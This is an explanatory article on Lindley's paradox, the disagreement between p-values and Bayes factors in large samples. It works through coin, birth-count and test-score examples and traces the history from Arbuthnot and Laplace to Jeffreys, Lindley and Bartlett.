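# Lindley's paradox: when a significant result supports the null hypothesis

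## The two tests and the disagreement between them

Lindley's paradox is a conflict between two standard ways of testing a statistical hypothesis. For example, a coin that lands heads 50,320 times in 100,000 tosses fails a test of fairness at the 5% level, yet another standard calculation on the same tosses can give a 97% probability that the coin is exactly fair. The test comes from frequentist statistics, which treats probability as the rate at which something happens over many repetitions. The calculation comes from Bayesian statistics, which also assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as data arrive. The two methods usually lead to the same conclusion in small experiments. They disagree in large ones when an estimate is only just far enough from the hypothesised value to count as significant.

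### One coin, tested twice

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis (H0), the hypothesis being tested, is that the probability of heads is 0.5. It is called a point null because it specifies a single value. The alternative hypothesis (H1) is that the probability is some other value.

The observed proportion of heads is 0.75, which is 0.25 above the null value. Whether that is far depends on the standard error (s), the typical sampling error of an estimate. For n tosses of a fair coin, s is the square root of 0.25/n, so 20 tosses give 0.112, and four times as many tosses would halve it. Dividing the distance from the null value by s gives z, the distance in standard errors, which here is 0.25/0.112, or 2.24.

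The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as far from the null as the one observed. Fifteen heads is five more than a fair coin yields on average, so the results at least that far out are 15 or more heads and 5 or fewer. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 tosses, 43,400 have one of these counts, so the p-value is 0.041. This p-value is two-sided because it counts departures in both directions. In large samples the p-value depends only on z, and a z of 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05. With only 20 tosses this approximation is poor and would give 0.025. The significance level (alpha) is the p-value below which the test rejects the null. At the customary 5% level, 15 heads out of 20 is significant, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

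This calculation does not use the alternative hypothesis. It gives each of the 43,400 sequences the probability it would have if the coin were fair, so there is no need to specify how a biased coin would behave.

The Bayesian calculation starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given a particular value of the parameter. A fair coin gives exactly 15 heads with probability 1.5%. A coin with a 0.75 chance of heads does so with probability 20%, one with a 0.9 chance with probability 3.2%, and one with a 0.3 chance almost never (0.004%). The alternative covers every biased coin, so it has no single likelihood until someone specifies how plausible each bias is. The prior under the alternative does this with a probability distribution over the parameter's values if the null is false. The prior scale (tau) is the typical size of departure from the null under this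 distribution. The simplest choice for a coin is a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, found by averaging the likelihood over the prior. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 20 heads is equally probable, so the probability of 15 heads under the alternative is 1/21, or 4.8%. The null allows only one value, so its marginal likelihood stays at 1.5%. The Bayes factor (B01) is the marginal likelihood of the null divided by that of the alternative. Values above 1 favour the null, and values below 1 favour the alternative. Here B01 is 0.31, so the 20 tosses favour the alternative by a factor of about three. Some papers report the inverse, BF10.

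To get from there to the probability of a hypothesis, one also needs the odds on it before the data:

posterior odds on H0 = B01 × prior odds on H0

With even prior odds, the posterior odds on the null equal B01. A B01 of 0.31 therefore gives the null a posterior probability (its probability after the data) of 24%, and a B01 of 19 gives it 95%. If the null's prior probability were 10%, a B01 of 19 would raise it only to 68%, and reaching 95% would take a B01 of 171.

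| Heads in 20 tosses | p-value | B01 (uniform prior) | Probability of H0, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 15 | 0.041 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.097 | 9% |
| 18 | 0.0004 | 0.0038 | 0.4% |

In a sample this small the two measures fall together, although a p-value of 0.041 does not mean a 4% probability that the coin is fair. An even split, as in the top row, gives a p-value of 1 whatever the number of tosses, but B01 rises from 2.7 for 5 heads in 10 tosses to 25 for 500 heads in 1,000. A Bayes factor can therefore show growing evidence for the null, which a p-value cannot.

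The Bayesian result also depends on the prior. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) points out that all frequentists will compute the same p-value from the same data and null, while two Bayesians with different prior scales can disagree even about which hypothesis the data favour.

Giving a single exact value a lump of prior probability has an early precedent in genetics. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2017) describes an example that the geneticist Haldane published in 1932. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12, and the "cross-over" proportion among the offspring is then exactly one half. Haldane put a prior probability of 11/12 on that value and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly between 0 and 0.5.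 For a family of 400 seedlings with 160 cross-overs, the probability of the exact value dropped to 2.8%, because a Bayes factor of about 1/390 outweighed prior odds of 11 to 1 in its favor. A significance test also rejects one half, since 160 is four standard errors below the expected 200.

### The paradox

Dennis Lindley, a Cambridge statistician, showed in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) that this agreement can break down completely. He considered the mean of a random sample from a normal distribution with known variance. He gave the null value some prior probability, spread the rest evenly over an interval around it, and supposed that the result fell exactly at the threshold of significance. Such a result can be significant at the 5% level while the posterior probability of the null is as high as 95%, even if its prior probability was quite small. More generally, for any significance level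 alpha and any prior probability of the null above zero, there is a sample size at which a result is significant at alpha while the null has a posterior probability of 1 − alpha.

Lindley called this the "strong contrast". *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) states the paradox in a milder form. Beyond some sample size, a p-value equal to alpha comes with a Bayes factor that favours the null, even if only slightly.

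The coin with 50,320 heads in 100,000 tosses shows how strongly the two tests can disagree. Its z is 2.02 and its p-value is 0.043. A fair coin gives exactly that count with a probability of about 1 in 3,070. Under the uniform prior, all counts from 0 to 100,000 are equally probable, so the alternative gives this one a probability of 1 in 100,001. B01, the ratio of the first probability to the second, is therefore about 33. With even prior odds, the probability that the coin is fair is 97%.

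Lindley compares different experiments that all end at the same z. In a larger experiment, the same z means a smaller departure from the null. A z of 1.96 corresponds to about 60% heads in 100 tosses, 51% in 10,000 and 50.1% in a million. This differs from tossing one biased coin more and more times, where z keeps rising and both methods eventually reject the null.

Lindley traced the disagreement to the significance test's use of an area under a curve, where the Bayesian calculation uses the curve's height. The p-value adds the probability of the observed result to the probabilities of all more extreme results, which did not occur. The Bayes factor uses only the probability of the observed result. If z is held fixed as the sample grows, the area stays the same, but the height of the null's curve at the observed estimate increases without limit. The mathematics is consistent, and *History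 and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) classes the disagreement as a veridical paradox, one whose contradiction is only apparent.

### Origin and name

Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who developed the Bayes factor into a working method, found the paradox before Lindley. He wrote in 1935 that the threshold for significance could not be a constant multiple of the standard error, because the multiple has to rise with the number of observations. Lindley credited him, but thought that Jeffreys had stressed the similarities between his tests and Fisher's and said little about the discrepancies. Wagenmakers and Ly disagree. They trace the theme through 16 articles and two books from 1935 to 1957 and argue that it was central to Jeffreys's system. They grant that he played down its practical importance, since he expected that opposite decisions "will be very rare".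 In December 1957, Bartlett's *A comment on D. V. Lindley's statistical paradox* corrected Lindley's formula, which had left out the width of the prior under the alternative, but the correction did not change the main conclusion.

The name has been unsettled ever since. According to Shafer (1982), in *Lindley's Paradox*, Lindley was the first to call the disagreement a paradox, but by 1980 he was calling it "Jeffreys' paradox", a name Shafer had seen nowhere else. Berger and Sellke (1987) gave both names. Lindley wrote in a 1989 obituary of Jeffreys that the paradox was "erroneously associated with my name". Many authors now write "Jeffreys–Lindley paradox".

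Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, complains that influential papers have used the name Lindley's paradox for a different effect, in which widening the prior while the data stay fixed also drives the probability of the null towards 1. Lovric calls that effect Bartlett's anomaly and keeps the older name for Lindley's case, in which the prior and the significance level stay fixed and the sample grows. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats both effects as readings of one paradox. Lovric's usage is clearer, since a remedy for the wide prior need not help with the large sample.

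### Evidence or error rate

How much the paradox undermines significance testing depends on what a small p-value is supposed to mean, and the founders of the subject disagreed about that. Ronald Fisher, whose 1925 book *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* made significance tests popular, took the p-value as a measure of the evidence against the null, with smaller values casting more doubt on it. According to *To P or not to P* (2013), he reasoned that when the p-value is small, either something unusual has happened or the null is false. He used the 5% line for convenience, noting that it falls at 1.96 standard errors, "or nearly 2".

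Fisher also held that an accurately computed p-value already fully accounts for sample size, so readers should be guided by the p-value alone. The two coins have similar p-values, 0.041 for 15 heads in 20 tosses and 0.043 for the coin tossed 100,000 times. But with even prior odds and a uniform prior, the null has a posterior probability of 24% for the first coin and 97% for the second. Someone who accepts those priors cannot also accept that the two results are about equally strong evidence against fairness, as Fisher's claim implies. A follower of Fisher can reject the priors, and much of the later argument is about whether that is reasonable.

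In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide "valuable evidence" about whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for rules that would keep mistakes rare over a long run of decisions. A rule can reject a true null, which is a Type I error, or fail to reject a false one, which is a Type II error. For example, the rule "reject fairness after 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer, in 20 tosses" makes a Type I error with 4.1% of fair coins. With coins whose true chance of heads is 0.7, it makes a Type II error 58% of the time, a rate that statisticians write as beta. Both rates are properties of the rule and can be calculated before the first toss. The rule gives the same decision for 15 heads as for 18, although Fisher would have seen far more evidence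 in the 18.

Textbooks and journals often report a p-value as if it were an error rate, a mistake that *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard, Bayarri and colleagues, 2003) examines. The difference matters a good deal for Lindley's paradox. A Neyman–Pearson test with alpha at 5% rejects only 5% of true nulls whatever the sample size, and no Bayes factor can make that false. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* recounts that Neyman and Pearson never recommended a fixed threshold and left the investigator to balance the two types of error. The investigator is therefore free to lower alpha as the sample grows. Lindley's objection to Neyman and Pearson was accordingly narrower than his objection to Fisher. He accepted that their use of alternative hypotheses gave a reason for working with tail areas, but saw nothing in their theory to justify using the same significance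 level for every sample size.

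## Testing one set of birth counts both ways

The usual teaching example of the paradox is a city that records 49,581 boys and 48,870 girls among its births. The null hypothesis is that the chance of a boy is exactly 0.5. Boys outnumber girls by 711 and make up 50.36% of the 98,451 births. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through both tests on these counts. Both use the binomial model, which assumes that every birth has the same chance of being a boy and that no birth affects another.

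### The significance test

If the chance of a boy is 0.5, the expected number of boys is half of 98,451, or 49,225.5. The standard deviation of the count is the square root of 98,451 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 156.9. The city has 355.5 more boys than expected, so z is 355.5/156.9, or 2.27, and the two-sided p-value is 0.023. The test rejects an even chance at the 5% level.

If each birth were equally likely to be a boy or a girl, about one in 43 cities of this size would have a count at least this far from the expected one. The p-value does not measure how far the share of boys is from 50%, since a town with 1,000 births and 53.6% boys would have about the same p-value.

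A confidence interval shows the size of the difference from a half. The standard error of the share of boys is 0.0016. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed share, 0.5036, gives a 95% interval from 0.5005 to 0.5067. The 95% means that intervals calculated this way contain the true share in 95% of repeated samples. The null value of 0.5 lies just outside this interval, and every value inside it is within 0.7 percentage points of a half.

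Sosa and colleagues also calculate that the test would reject the null 62% of the time if the true share were the observed 0.5036. They take this as a sign that the test has limited sensitivity to so small a departure. But this figure gives no information beyond the p-value. If the true departure equals the observed one, z varies around 2.27 from sample to sample and exceeds 1.96 about 62% of the time. Any result with a z of 2.27 would give the same 62%, whatever the sample size.

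### The Bayes factor

Under the null, the probability of exactly 49,581 boys is 0.000195, or about 1 in 5,100. It is small mainly because so many counts are possible. Even if the chance of a boy is 0.5036, the value that fits best, the probability of this count is only 0.0025. A small probability for the exact count is therefore not evidence against the null unless it is also small compared with the probability under the alternative.

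Sosa and colleagues use the same uniform prior as in the coin example, so every count from 0 to 98,451 is equally probable under the alternative. One way to see why is to replace the births with random numbers. Draw a number between 0 and 1 to serve as the chance of a boy. Then draw one more number for each birth, and call the birth a boy if its number is lower than the first. All 98,452 numbers come from the same uniform distribution, so the first is equally likely to take any place when they are put in order. Its place determines the number of boys, so every number of boys is equally likely too. Calculus gives the same answer. For n births, k boys and a chance θ of a boy, the average of the binomial probability over all values of θ is

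∫ C(n,k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = C(n,k) × k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

where C(n,k) is the number of orders in which k boys and n − k girls can arrive. The probability of the observed count under the alternative is therefore 1/98,452, or 0.0000102.

Dividing 0.000195 by 0.0000102 gives a B01 of 19.2. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null is 19.2/20.2, or 95%. Sosa and colleagues reproduce a widely used scale from Kass and Raftery (1995), in which a factor between 3 and 20 is "positive" evidence and one between 20 and 150 is "strong". This result is therefore positive evidence, just short of strong.

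B01 is 19 even though a chance of 0.5036 fits the counts better than 0.5 does, making them 13 times more probable. The uniform prior gives only 0.7% of its probability to the chances that fit better than 0.5, which lie between 0.5 and about 0.507. Most of the rest goes to values such as 0.3 or 0.8, which make these counts practically impossible. A prior that put more weight on small departures from 0.5 would give a lower Bayes factor.

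The 95% also comes from comparing the null with only one alternative. If the binomial model were wrong, both hypotheses would be wrong, and the 95% would not show it.

Sosa and colleagues then use the Bayes factor as a test, rejecting the null whenever B01 is below 1. In their simulations with an even chance of a boy, this rule rejects the null only 0.09% of the time, compared with 5% for the significance test. When the true share of boys is 0.5036, it rejects the null only 14.5% of the time, compared with 62% for the significance test. With this many births, the Bayes factor with a uniform prior works like a much stricter significance test.

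### Do the counts look like real births?

Boys outnumber girls at birth nearly everywhere. *Sex ratio in sibships with twins* reports that national registers of white populations almost always show about 106 boys for every 100 girls, a male share of 0.515. CDC's *More Boys Born Than Girls* (2005) reports that boys outnumbered girls in the United States in every year from 1940 to 2002. National male shares are typically between about 0.512 and 0.515.

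An ordinary city with 98,451 births would therefore have some 2,400 to 3,000 more boys than girls, compared with 711 more in the example. Its z against an even chance would be about 7.5 to 9.4, and both methods would easily reject the null. The counts in the example are too even for ordinary births. They lie 5.3 standard errors below a share of 0.512 and more than 7 below 0.515. They are also about 80,000 times more probable if the chance of a boy is 0.5 than if it is 0.512. Anyone who found these figures in a real register should ask how the births were recorded before accepting either method's result.

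The counts are best treated as a teaching example, since they probably do not come from a register. Sosa and colleagues introduce them with "consider a city". A textbook problem in *2.8 Exercises* begins "assume that in a city" and spreads the same counts over 20 years. Neither names the city or a source. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) uses a different hypothetical city, with 28,298 boys and 27,801 girls born in one year. The share of boys is again just above a half, at 0.504. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018. The two-sided value is 0.036, and a uniform prior gives a B01 of about 21.

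The binomial model also fixes how much the number of boys should vary, and real births can vary more. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (Hjort, 2026) analyses records of the first eight children in each of 38,495 families in nineteenth-century Saxony. If every birth had the same chance of being a girl, about 192 of these families would have had eight boys and 117 eight girls, but the actual numbers were 264 and 161. The variance in the number of girls per family was 1.081 times the binomial value, far above what chance would produce with so many families.

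Hjort considers two explanations for the extra variation, which fit the records about equally well. The chance of a girl may differ between couples, lying between about 0.40 and 0.57 for 95% of them. Alternatively, each child may be slightly more likely to have the same sex as the one before, with a correlation of about 0.04. In either case the extra variation comes from siblings, so a population with one child per family would have none.

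Extra variation makes the true standard error larger than the binomial one, so the calculated z is too large. Raising the variance by the Saxon figure of 8.1% would only lower z from 2.27 to 2.18 and raise the p-value from 0.023 to 0.029. Few of a real city's births over a limited period would come from families of eight, so the correction would probably be even smaller.

Differences between years can matter more. Campbell, in *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio*, found that the yearly share of boys in London christenings from 1629 to 1710 had about twice the variance expected by chance. If the variance of the count in the example were also twice the binomial value, z would fall to 1.60 and the p-value would rise to 0.11. The 98,451 births would carry about as much information as half that number of independent ones, and B01 would rise to about 49. The test would no longer reject the null,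 and the conflict would disappear. An error in the assumed variance that would be harmless in a small study can change the result of a large one, because the departure being tested is so small.

The reason for London's extra variation is uncertain. Campbell suspects epidemics, and notes that the historian Anders Hald blamed errors in the data. At least one entry in the records is suspicious. The figures for 1704, 6,113 boys and 5,738 girls, are the same as for 1674, and the total is more than 3,500 lower than in either 1703 or 1705.

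### Births as a test case since 1710

The London figures come from one of the first significance tests. John Arbuthnot, a physician to Queen Anne, noticed that boys had outnumbered girls at christenings in each of the 82 years. In *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), he reasoned that if each birth were equally likely to be a boy or a girl, boys would outnumber girls in a given year with probability at most one half, because ties are possible. The probability of 82 such years in a row is then at most one half to the power 82, or about 1 in 4.8 million billion billion. He concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs", and that Providence supplied extra boys to replace the men who died in dangerous work.

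The mathematicians Nicolas Bernoulli and Willem 's Gravesande argued over this conclusion in 1712, in letters collected as *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence*. Arbuthnot had also thought that chance would make the balance of the sexes vary more from year to year. Bernoulli answered that chance need not make boys and girls equally likely. He averaged the London ratios to set the odds of a boy at 7,237 to 6,763, a share of 0.517, and supposed 14,000 births a year. He then calculated odds of at least 303 to 1 that the number of boys in any one year would be within 200 of its expected value, and a probability of about 72% that it would stay within that range for a hundred years running. A steady majority of boys therefore needed no yearly intervention.

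Bernoulli's calculation was an early check of a binomial model, but it tested only whether the ratio was too steady, not whether it varied too much. Based on the actual number of christenings in each year, the two years he picked out as the most extreme, 1661 and 1703, each lie about 3.6 standard errors from his average. If his model were right, the chance of even one such year in 82 would be only about 3%.

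's Gravesande accepted Bernoulli's mathematics but defended Arbuthnot. In *Démonstration Mathématique du soin que Dieu prend*, he scaled every year to the average of 11,429 births. The number of boys then always lies between 5,745 and 6,128. With an even chance, a single year would fall in that range with a probability of about 29%, and the odds against 82 such years in a row are a 44-digit number to one. He had taken the range from the same records he was testing, which exaggerates the result, though Arbuthnot's simpler count of years is already overwhelming evidence. Bernoulli agreed that an even chance was untenable and concluded that in London "the birth of a boy is easier", though the test could not show why. By the end they agreed on the test and differed mainly over what Arbuthnot had meant by his argument.

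Pierre-Simon Laplace brought the uniform prior to the problem. He had taken up the probability of causes in the 1770s, in work published in 1781 as *Mémoire sur les probabilités*. He later applied the prior, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, to the 393,386 boys and 377,555 girls baptised in Paris between 1745 and 1784. He found a probability of less than 1 in 10⁷² that the chance of a boy is no more than a half, so he considered the greater chance of a boy as well established as the best-attested historical facts. He was asking which sex is more likely, not whether the chance is exactly even, and he gave the value 0.5 no prior probability of its own.

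Laplace also warned against explaining differences that chance could produce. In the small town of Vitteaux, 212 girls and 203 boys were born over five years. His method gave a probability of 0.67 that a birth there was more likely to be a girl than a boy, which he thought much too low to outweigh the pattern of more boys everywhere else.

The Paris share of boys was unusually low. Boys made up 51.0% of baptisms there and 51.3% of births in London, and Laplace put the odds at more than 300,000 to 1 that London's true share was higher. He attributed the difference to the foundling hospital, whose infants were included in the Paris baptisms. He suggested that parents in the surrounding country more often kept their sons and sent their daughters to the hospital. Boys were only 50.6% of the foundlings baptised between 1745 and 1809. The share also varies between social groups. Poisson reported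 in *Mémoire sur la proportion des naissances des filles et des garçons* (1829) that France as a whole had 16 boys for every 15 girls, but nearer 21 to 20 among children born outside marriage. The share in the teaching example is lower than in any of these groups, including the foundlings.

The teaching example's result is unusual. When the same calculation is applied to Laplace's counts, both methods firmly reject an even chance in all three of his large records, and neither rejects it in Vitteaux. The methods conflict only for the two invented cities.

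| Births | Boys | Girls | Share of boys | z | B01 (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching example | 49,581 | 48,870 | 50.4% | 2.27 | 19 |
| Second invented city | 28,298 | 27,801 | 50.4% | 2.10 | 21 |
| Vitteaux, five years | 203 | 212 | 48.9% | −0.44 | 15 |
| Paris foundlings, 1745–1809 | 163,499 | 159,405 | 50.6% | 7.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Paris baptisms, 1745–1784 | 393,386 | 377,555 | 51.0% | 18.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
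| London births, 1664–1758 | 737,629 | 698,958 | 51.3% | 32.3 | about 10⁻²²³ |

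## Finding when the two verdicts separate

A formula for the Bayes factor shows which combinations of z and sample size make the significance test and the Bayesian test disagree. The formula is exact for the mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, and a good approximation for proportions and many other estimates in large samples.

### The Bayes factor for a normal mean

Suppose scores on a test have a national average of 100 and a standard deviation (σ) of 15 points. A researcher tests 10,000 people from one region, and the null hypothesis is that the region's true mean is exactly 100. The standard error of the sample mean is s = σ/√n, or 0.15 points. The sample mean is 100.3, so z is 2.0, the p-value is 0.046, and the significance test rejects the null.

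A mean can take any value on a continuous scale, so the Bayes factor compares the heights of two probability curves at the observed mean. If the null is true, the sample mean follows a normal curve centred on 100 with standard deviation s. The height of that curve at the observed mean is

(1/(s√(2π))) × exp(−z²/2)

where exp(x) stands for e to the power x. With these numbers the height is 0.36.

Under the alternative, the true mean is unknown and needs a prior. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on the null value with standard deviation τ, the prior scale. Two things then move the sample mean away from 100. One is the region's true departure, with variance τ², and the other is sampling error, with variance s². They are independent, so their variances add, and the sample mean follows a normal curve centred on 100 with variance τ² + s². Its height at the observed mean is

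(1/√(2π(τ² + s²))) × exp(−(z²/2) × s²/(τ² + s²))

With τ set to 15 points, this height is 0.0266. Dividing the null's height by the alternative's gives the Bayes factor:

B01 = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

In the example, B01 is 13.5, so the data that reject the null at the 5% level also favour it by more than 13 to 1.

When s is much smaller than τ, the formula simplifies to roughly

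B01 ≈ (τ/s) × exp(−z²/2)

This expression depends on the sample size n through s = σ/√n, so the factor τ/s equals (τ/σ) × √n. For a given z, the Bayes factor therefore grows in proportion to √n, while the p-value stays the same.

With 100 people and the same z of 2.0, s is 1.5 points and the sample mean is 103. At that mean, the null's curve has a height of 0.036 and the alternative's 0.026, so B01 is only 1.4. B01 grows with the sample size because going from 100 people to 10,000 makes the null's curve ten times as tall at the observed mean. The height of the alternative's curve barely changes, because nearly all of its width comes from τ.

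The growth does not require a normal prior. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) derives the same result for any prior that is nearly flat within a few standard errors of the estimate. The height of the alternative's curve is then the prior density at the estimate. For the birth counts, the uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. With s at 0.0016, the height of the null's curve is 19.2, so B01 is also 19.2, the same value that exact counting gave.

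### The same z in larger samples

The prior used for the test scores is a unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation. Its scale equals the standard deviation of a single observation, so τ = σ and τ²/s² = n. The formula then depends only on z and n:

B01 = √(1 + n) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

The next table holds z at 1.96, so the p-value is 0.05 in every row.

| Sample size | Distance of the estimate from the null | B01 | Probability of H0, from even prior odds |
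|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.062σ | 4.6 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.020σ | 15 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.0062σ | 46 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020σ | 146 | 99.3% |

The break-even point, where B01 is 1, is about 42 observations. In smaller samples, a result at the 5% threshold is only weak evidence against the null. That evidence is strongest at about three observations, where B01 reaches its minimum of 0.47, or barely 2 to 1 against the null. In larger samples, the same result favours the null. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* gives 16,818 observations as the sample size at which such a result raises the probability of the null from 50% to 95%. For someone who already thought the null ten times as likely as the alternative, 164 observations are enough to reach 95%.

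### The disputed range

For each sample size, there is also a value of z at which the data favour neither hypothesis. Setting B01 to 1 and solving for z gives

z² = (1 + 1/n) × ln(1 + n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next table lists these break-even values, next to the critical ratios that Jeffreys published in 1936 for a slightly different prior.

| Sample size | z at which B01 = 1 | p-value at that z | Jeffreys's critical ratio (1936) |
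|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 0.031 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.0085 | 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.0024 | 2.96 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.0007 | 3.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.0002 | – |

When z lies between 1.96 and the break-even value, the test rejects the null at the 5% level while the Bayes factor favours it. The upper end of this range is 2.16 with 100 observations and 3.72 with a million. With 10 observations the disagreement reverses, and a z between 1.62 and 1.96 is not significant even though the Bayes factor slightly favours the alternative.

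The range widens when measured in standard errors, but in a large study it covers only tiny departures from the null value. In the test-score example with 10,000 people, it includes sample means from about 100.29 to 100.46 (and their mirror images below 100). With a million people, it runs from about 100.03 to 100.06, again with mirror images below 100.

The upper end of the range rises very slowly, because in large samples the break-even z² is close to ln n. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* proves that this logarithm appears for any smooth prior with positive density at the null value. The choice of prior only adds a constant to the break-even z². Prior odds also add a constant if the aim is to find where the two hypotheses are equally probable. Starting with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the null adds 4.6, as much as a hundredfold increase in the sample size.

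In almost any real study, the two verdicts therefore agree on strong results. By the approximate formula, B01 favours the null only if τ/s exceeds exp(z²/2), which is about 7 at a z of 2, 90 at 3, 3,000 at 4 and 270,000 at 5. Under a unit-information prior, the verdicts begin to conflict at about 8,100 observations for a z of 3 and about 72 billion for a z of 5. Cousins reports that in some particle-physics searches τ/s is large enough for B01 to favour the null at a z of 4.

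### The original calculations

Lindley obtained his figures with a flat prior over an interval around the null value. If the interval has length L, the prior density inside it is 1/L, and the Bayes factor in a large sample is

B01 = (L/(s√(2π))) × exp(−z²/2)

Lindley's formula omitted L, so his numbers are correct for an interval of length 1. With even prior odds and a z of 1.96, his formula for the posterior probability of the null becomes

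0.0584/(0.0584 + σ/√n)

where 0.0584 is exp(−1.96²/2) divided by √(2π). Lindley tabulated the result. When σ is 1, the null has a probability of 0.16 at 10 observations, 0.37 at 100, 0.50 near 300, 0.85 at 10,000 and 0.95 at 100,000. He concluded that a result significant at the 5% level gives real cause to doubt the null in a sample of fewer than 10 and only slight cause in one of 10 to 100. At about 300, it leaves the probability of the null where it started.

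Lindley's break-even point of about 300 is well above the 42 found earlier because his interval is only one σ long. His prior therefore puts about 2.5 times as much density near the null as the unit-information prior does, which makes it harder for the data to favor the null. In large samples, Lindley's prior requires about 6.3 times as many observations to give the same Bayes factor.

Lindley overstated how quickly the two verdicts separate. He wrote that the "strong contrast" between a significant result and a 95% probability for the null appears at about 10,000 observations, but his own table gives 85% there. He made the same mistake in his example of a telepathy experiment, in which a subject without special powers would guess correctly one time in five. He correctly calculated that a run of 48 trials significant at the 5% level would leave an open-minded reader exactly as undecided as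 before. But he also wrote that 1,600 such trials would raise the probability of no telepathy to 95%, when his formula gives 85% and reaches 95% only at about 17,000 trials. The paradox still holds, because the probability of the null approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Jeffreys had published equivalent figures two decades earlier. In a 1936 article that Wagenmakers and Ly reproduce, he considered whether to add a new term to an equation fitted by least squares. By his criterion, the observations support the term only if

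z² > ln(2n/π)

In large samples this matches the formula for the unit-information prior, except that the prior density near the null is about 25% higher, so Jeffreys's critical ratios are slightly lower. Jeffreys also described the range where the two verdicts differ. He wrote that the usual practice was to accept a departure as genuine at two or three standard errors. With 100,000 observations, anyone using a threshold of two would accept coefficients between 2 and 3.33 standard errors as real even though the observations had made them less probable.

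In Jeffreys's 1935 table for comparing two proportions, the critical ratio only doubled while the samples grew 2,500-fold. He included the column of ratios to show how little they varied. In 1938 he calculated the Bayes factor, B01, at Fisher's 5% point for the t-test, which tests a mean when the standard deviation has to be estimated. B01 stayed between 0.52 and 0.72 for samples of 5 to 30. He thought people's cautious use of the 5% rule suited samples of up to about 30, but that the rule was "definitely too lax" for large ones.

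### Why the threshold rises with the sample

Jeffreys explained the rising threshold as an allowance for selection. The null specifies one value, while the alternative allows a wide range, from which we select the value that best fits the data. That value would fit well even if the null were true, so the comparison has to account for how many others were available. The Bayes factor does this by averaging the likelihood over the whole prior.

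In the test-score example, the allowance grows with the sample size. With 100 people and a sample mean of 103, the true means within two standard errors of the estimate range from 100 to 106 and have a prior probability of 16%. With 10,000 people and a sample mean of 100.3, they range only from 100 to 100.6 and have a prior probability of 1.6%. The more precise experiment has ruled out far more of the values the alternative allows. A sample mean two standard errors from 100 is somewhat surprising if the null is true, but if the alternative is true, it is surprising that the true mean lies so close to 100 when it could have been almost anywhere between 70 and 130. Jeffreys advised that we "adopt the less remarkable coincidence".

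Skipping the allowance would remove the conflict, but then no data could ever support the null. If the alternative could use only its best-fitting value, the ratio of the two heights would be exp(−z²/2), whatever the sample size. This ratio favours the alternative by almost 7 to 1 at a z of 1.96, and it can never rise above 1. It differs from the Bayes factor by the factor s/τ. Cousins notes that physicists and statisticians often call s/τ the "Ockham factor" because it penalises a hypothesis for being vague.

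Jeffreys also argued that if a thorough investigation finds no effect, we should be more confident that there is none than after a brief one. The formula has this property, because an estimate exactly at the null value gives a B01 of √(1 + n), which is about 10 for 100 observations and 100 for 10,000. Evidence for the null accumulates slowly. Under a uniform prior, a perfectly even split takes about 160 tosses to favour a fair coin by 10 to 1, whereas seven heads in a row count against it by more than 10 to 1.

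If B01 at a z of zero increases with the sample size, so does the threshold, the z needed to bring B01 down to 1. Anyone who wants the support for a true null to grow with the data therefore can't use a threshold at a fixed number of standard errors.

Jeffreys pointed out in 1937 that keeping a fixed threshold requires one of two beliefs. The first is that the null becomes less probable in advance simply because the researcher plans to collect more data. Jeffreys called a prior probability that varies with the number of observations "absurd". The second is that the real effect, if there is one, has the same chance of exceeding the standard error however small the standard error becomes. This is less strange if researchers choose large samples because they expect small effects, as Bartlett later suggested. But Wagenmakers and Ly reply that researchers also collect large samples because they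 have the money or the data are easy to get.

### The conditions for a conflict

In another example from 1937, Jeffreys compared two experiments with the same estimate, 1.0, and the same standard error, about 0.5. One had five observations, each with a standard error of 1.2, and the other had 100, each with a standard error of 5. He thought the difference might deserve attention in the smaller experiment but not in the larger one. His judgment matches the unit-information formula, which gives a B01 of 0.46 for five observations and 1.4 for 100.

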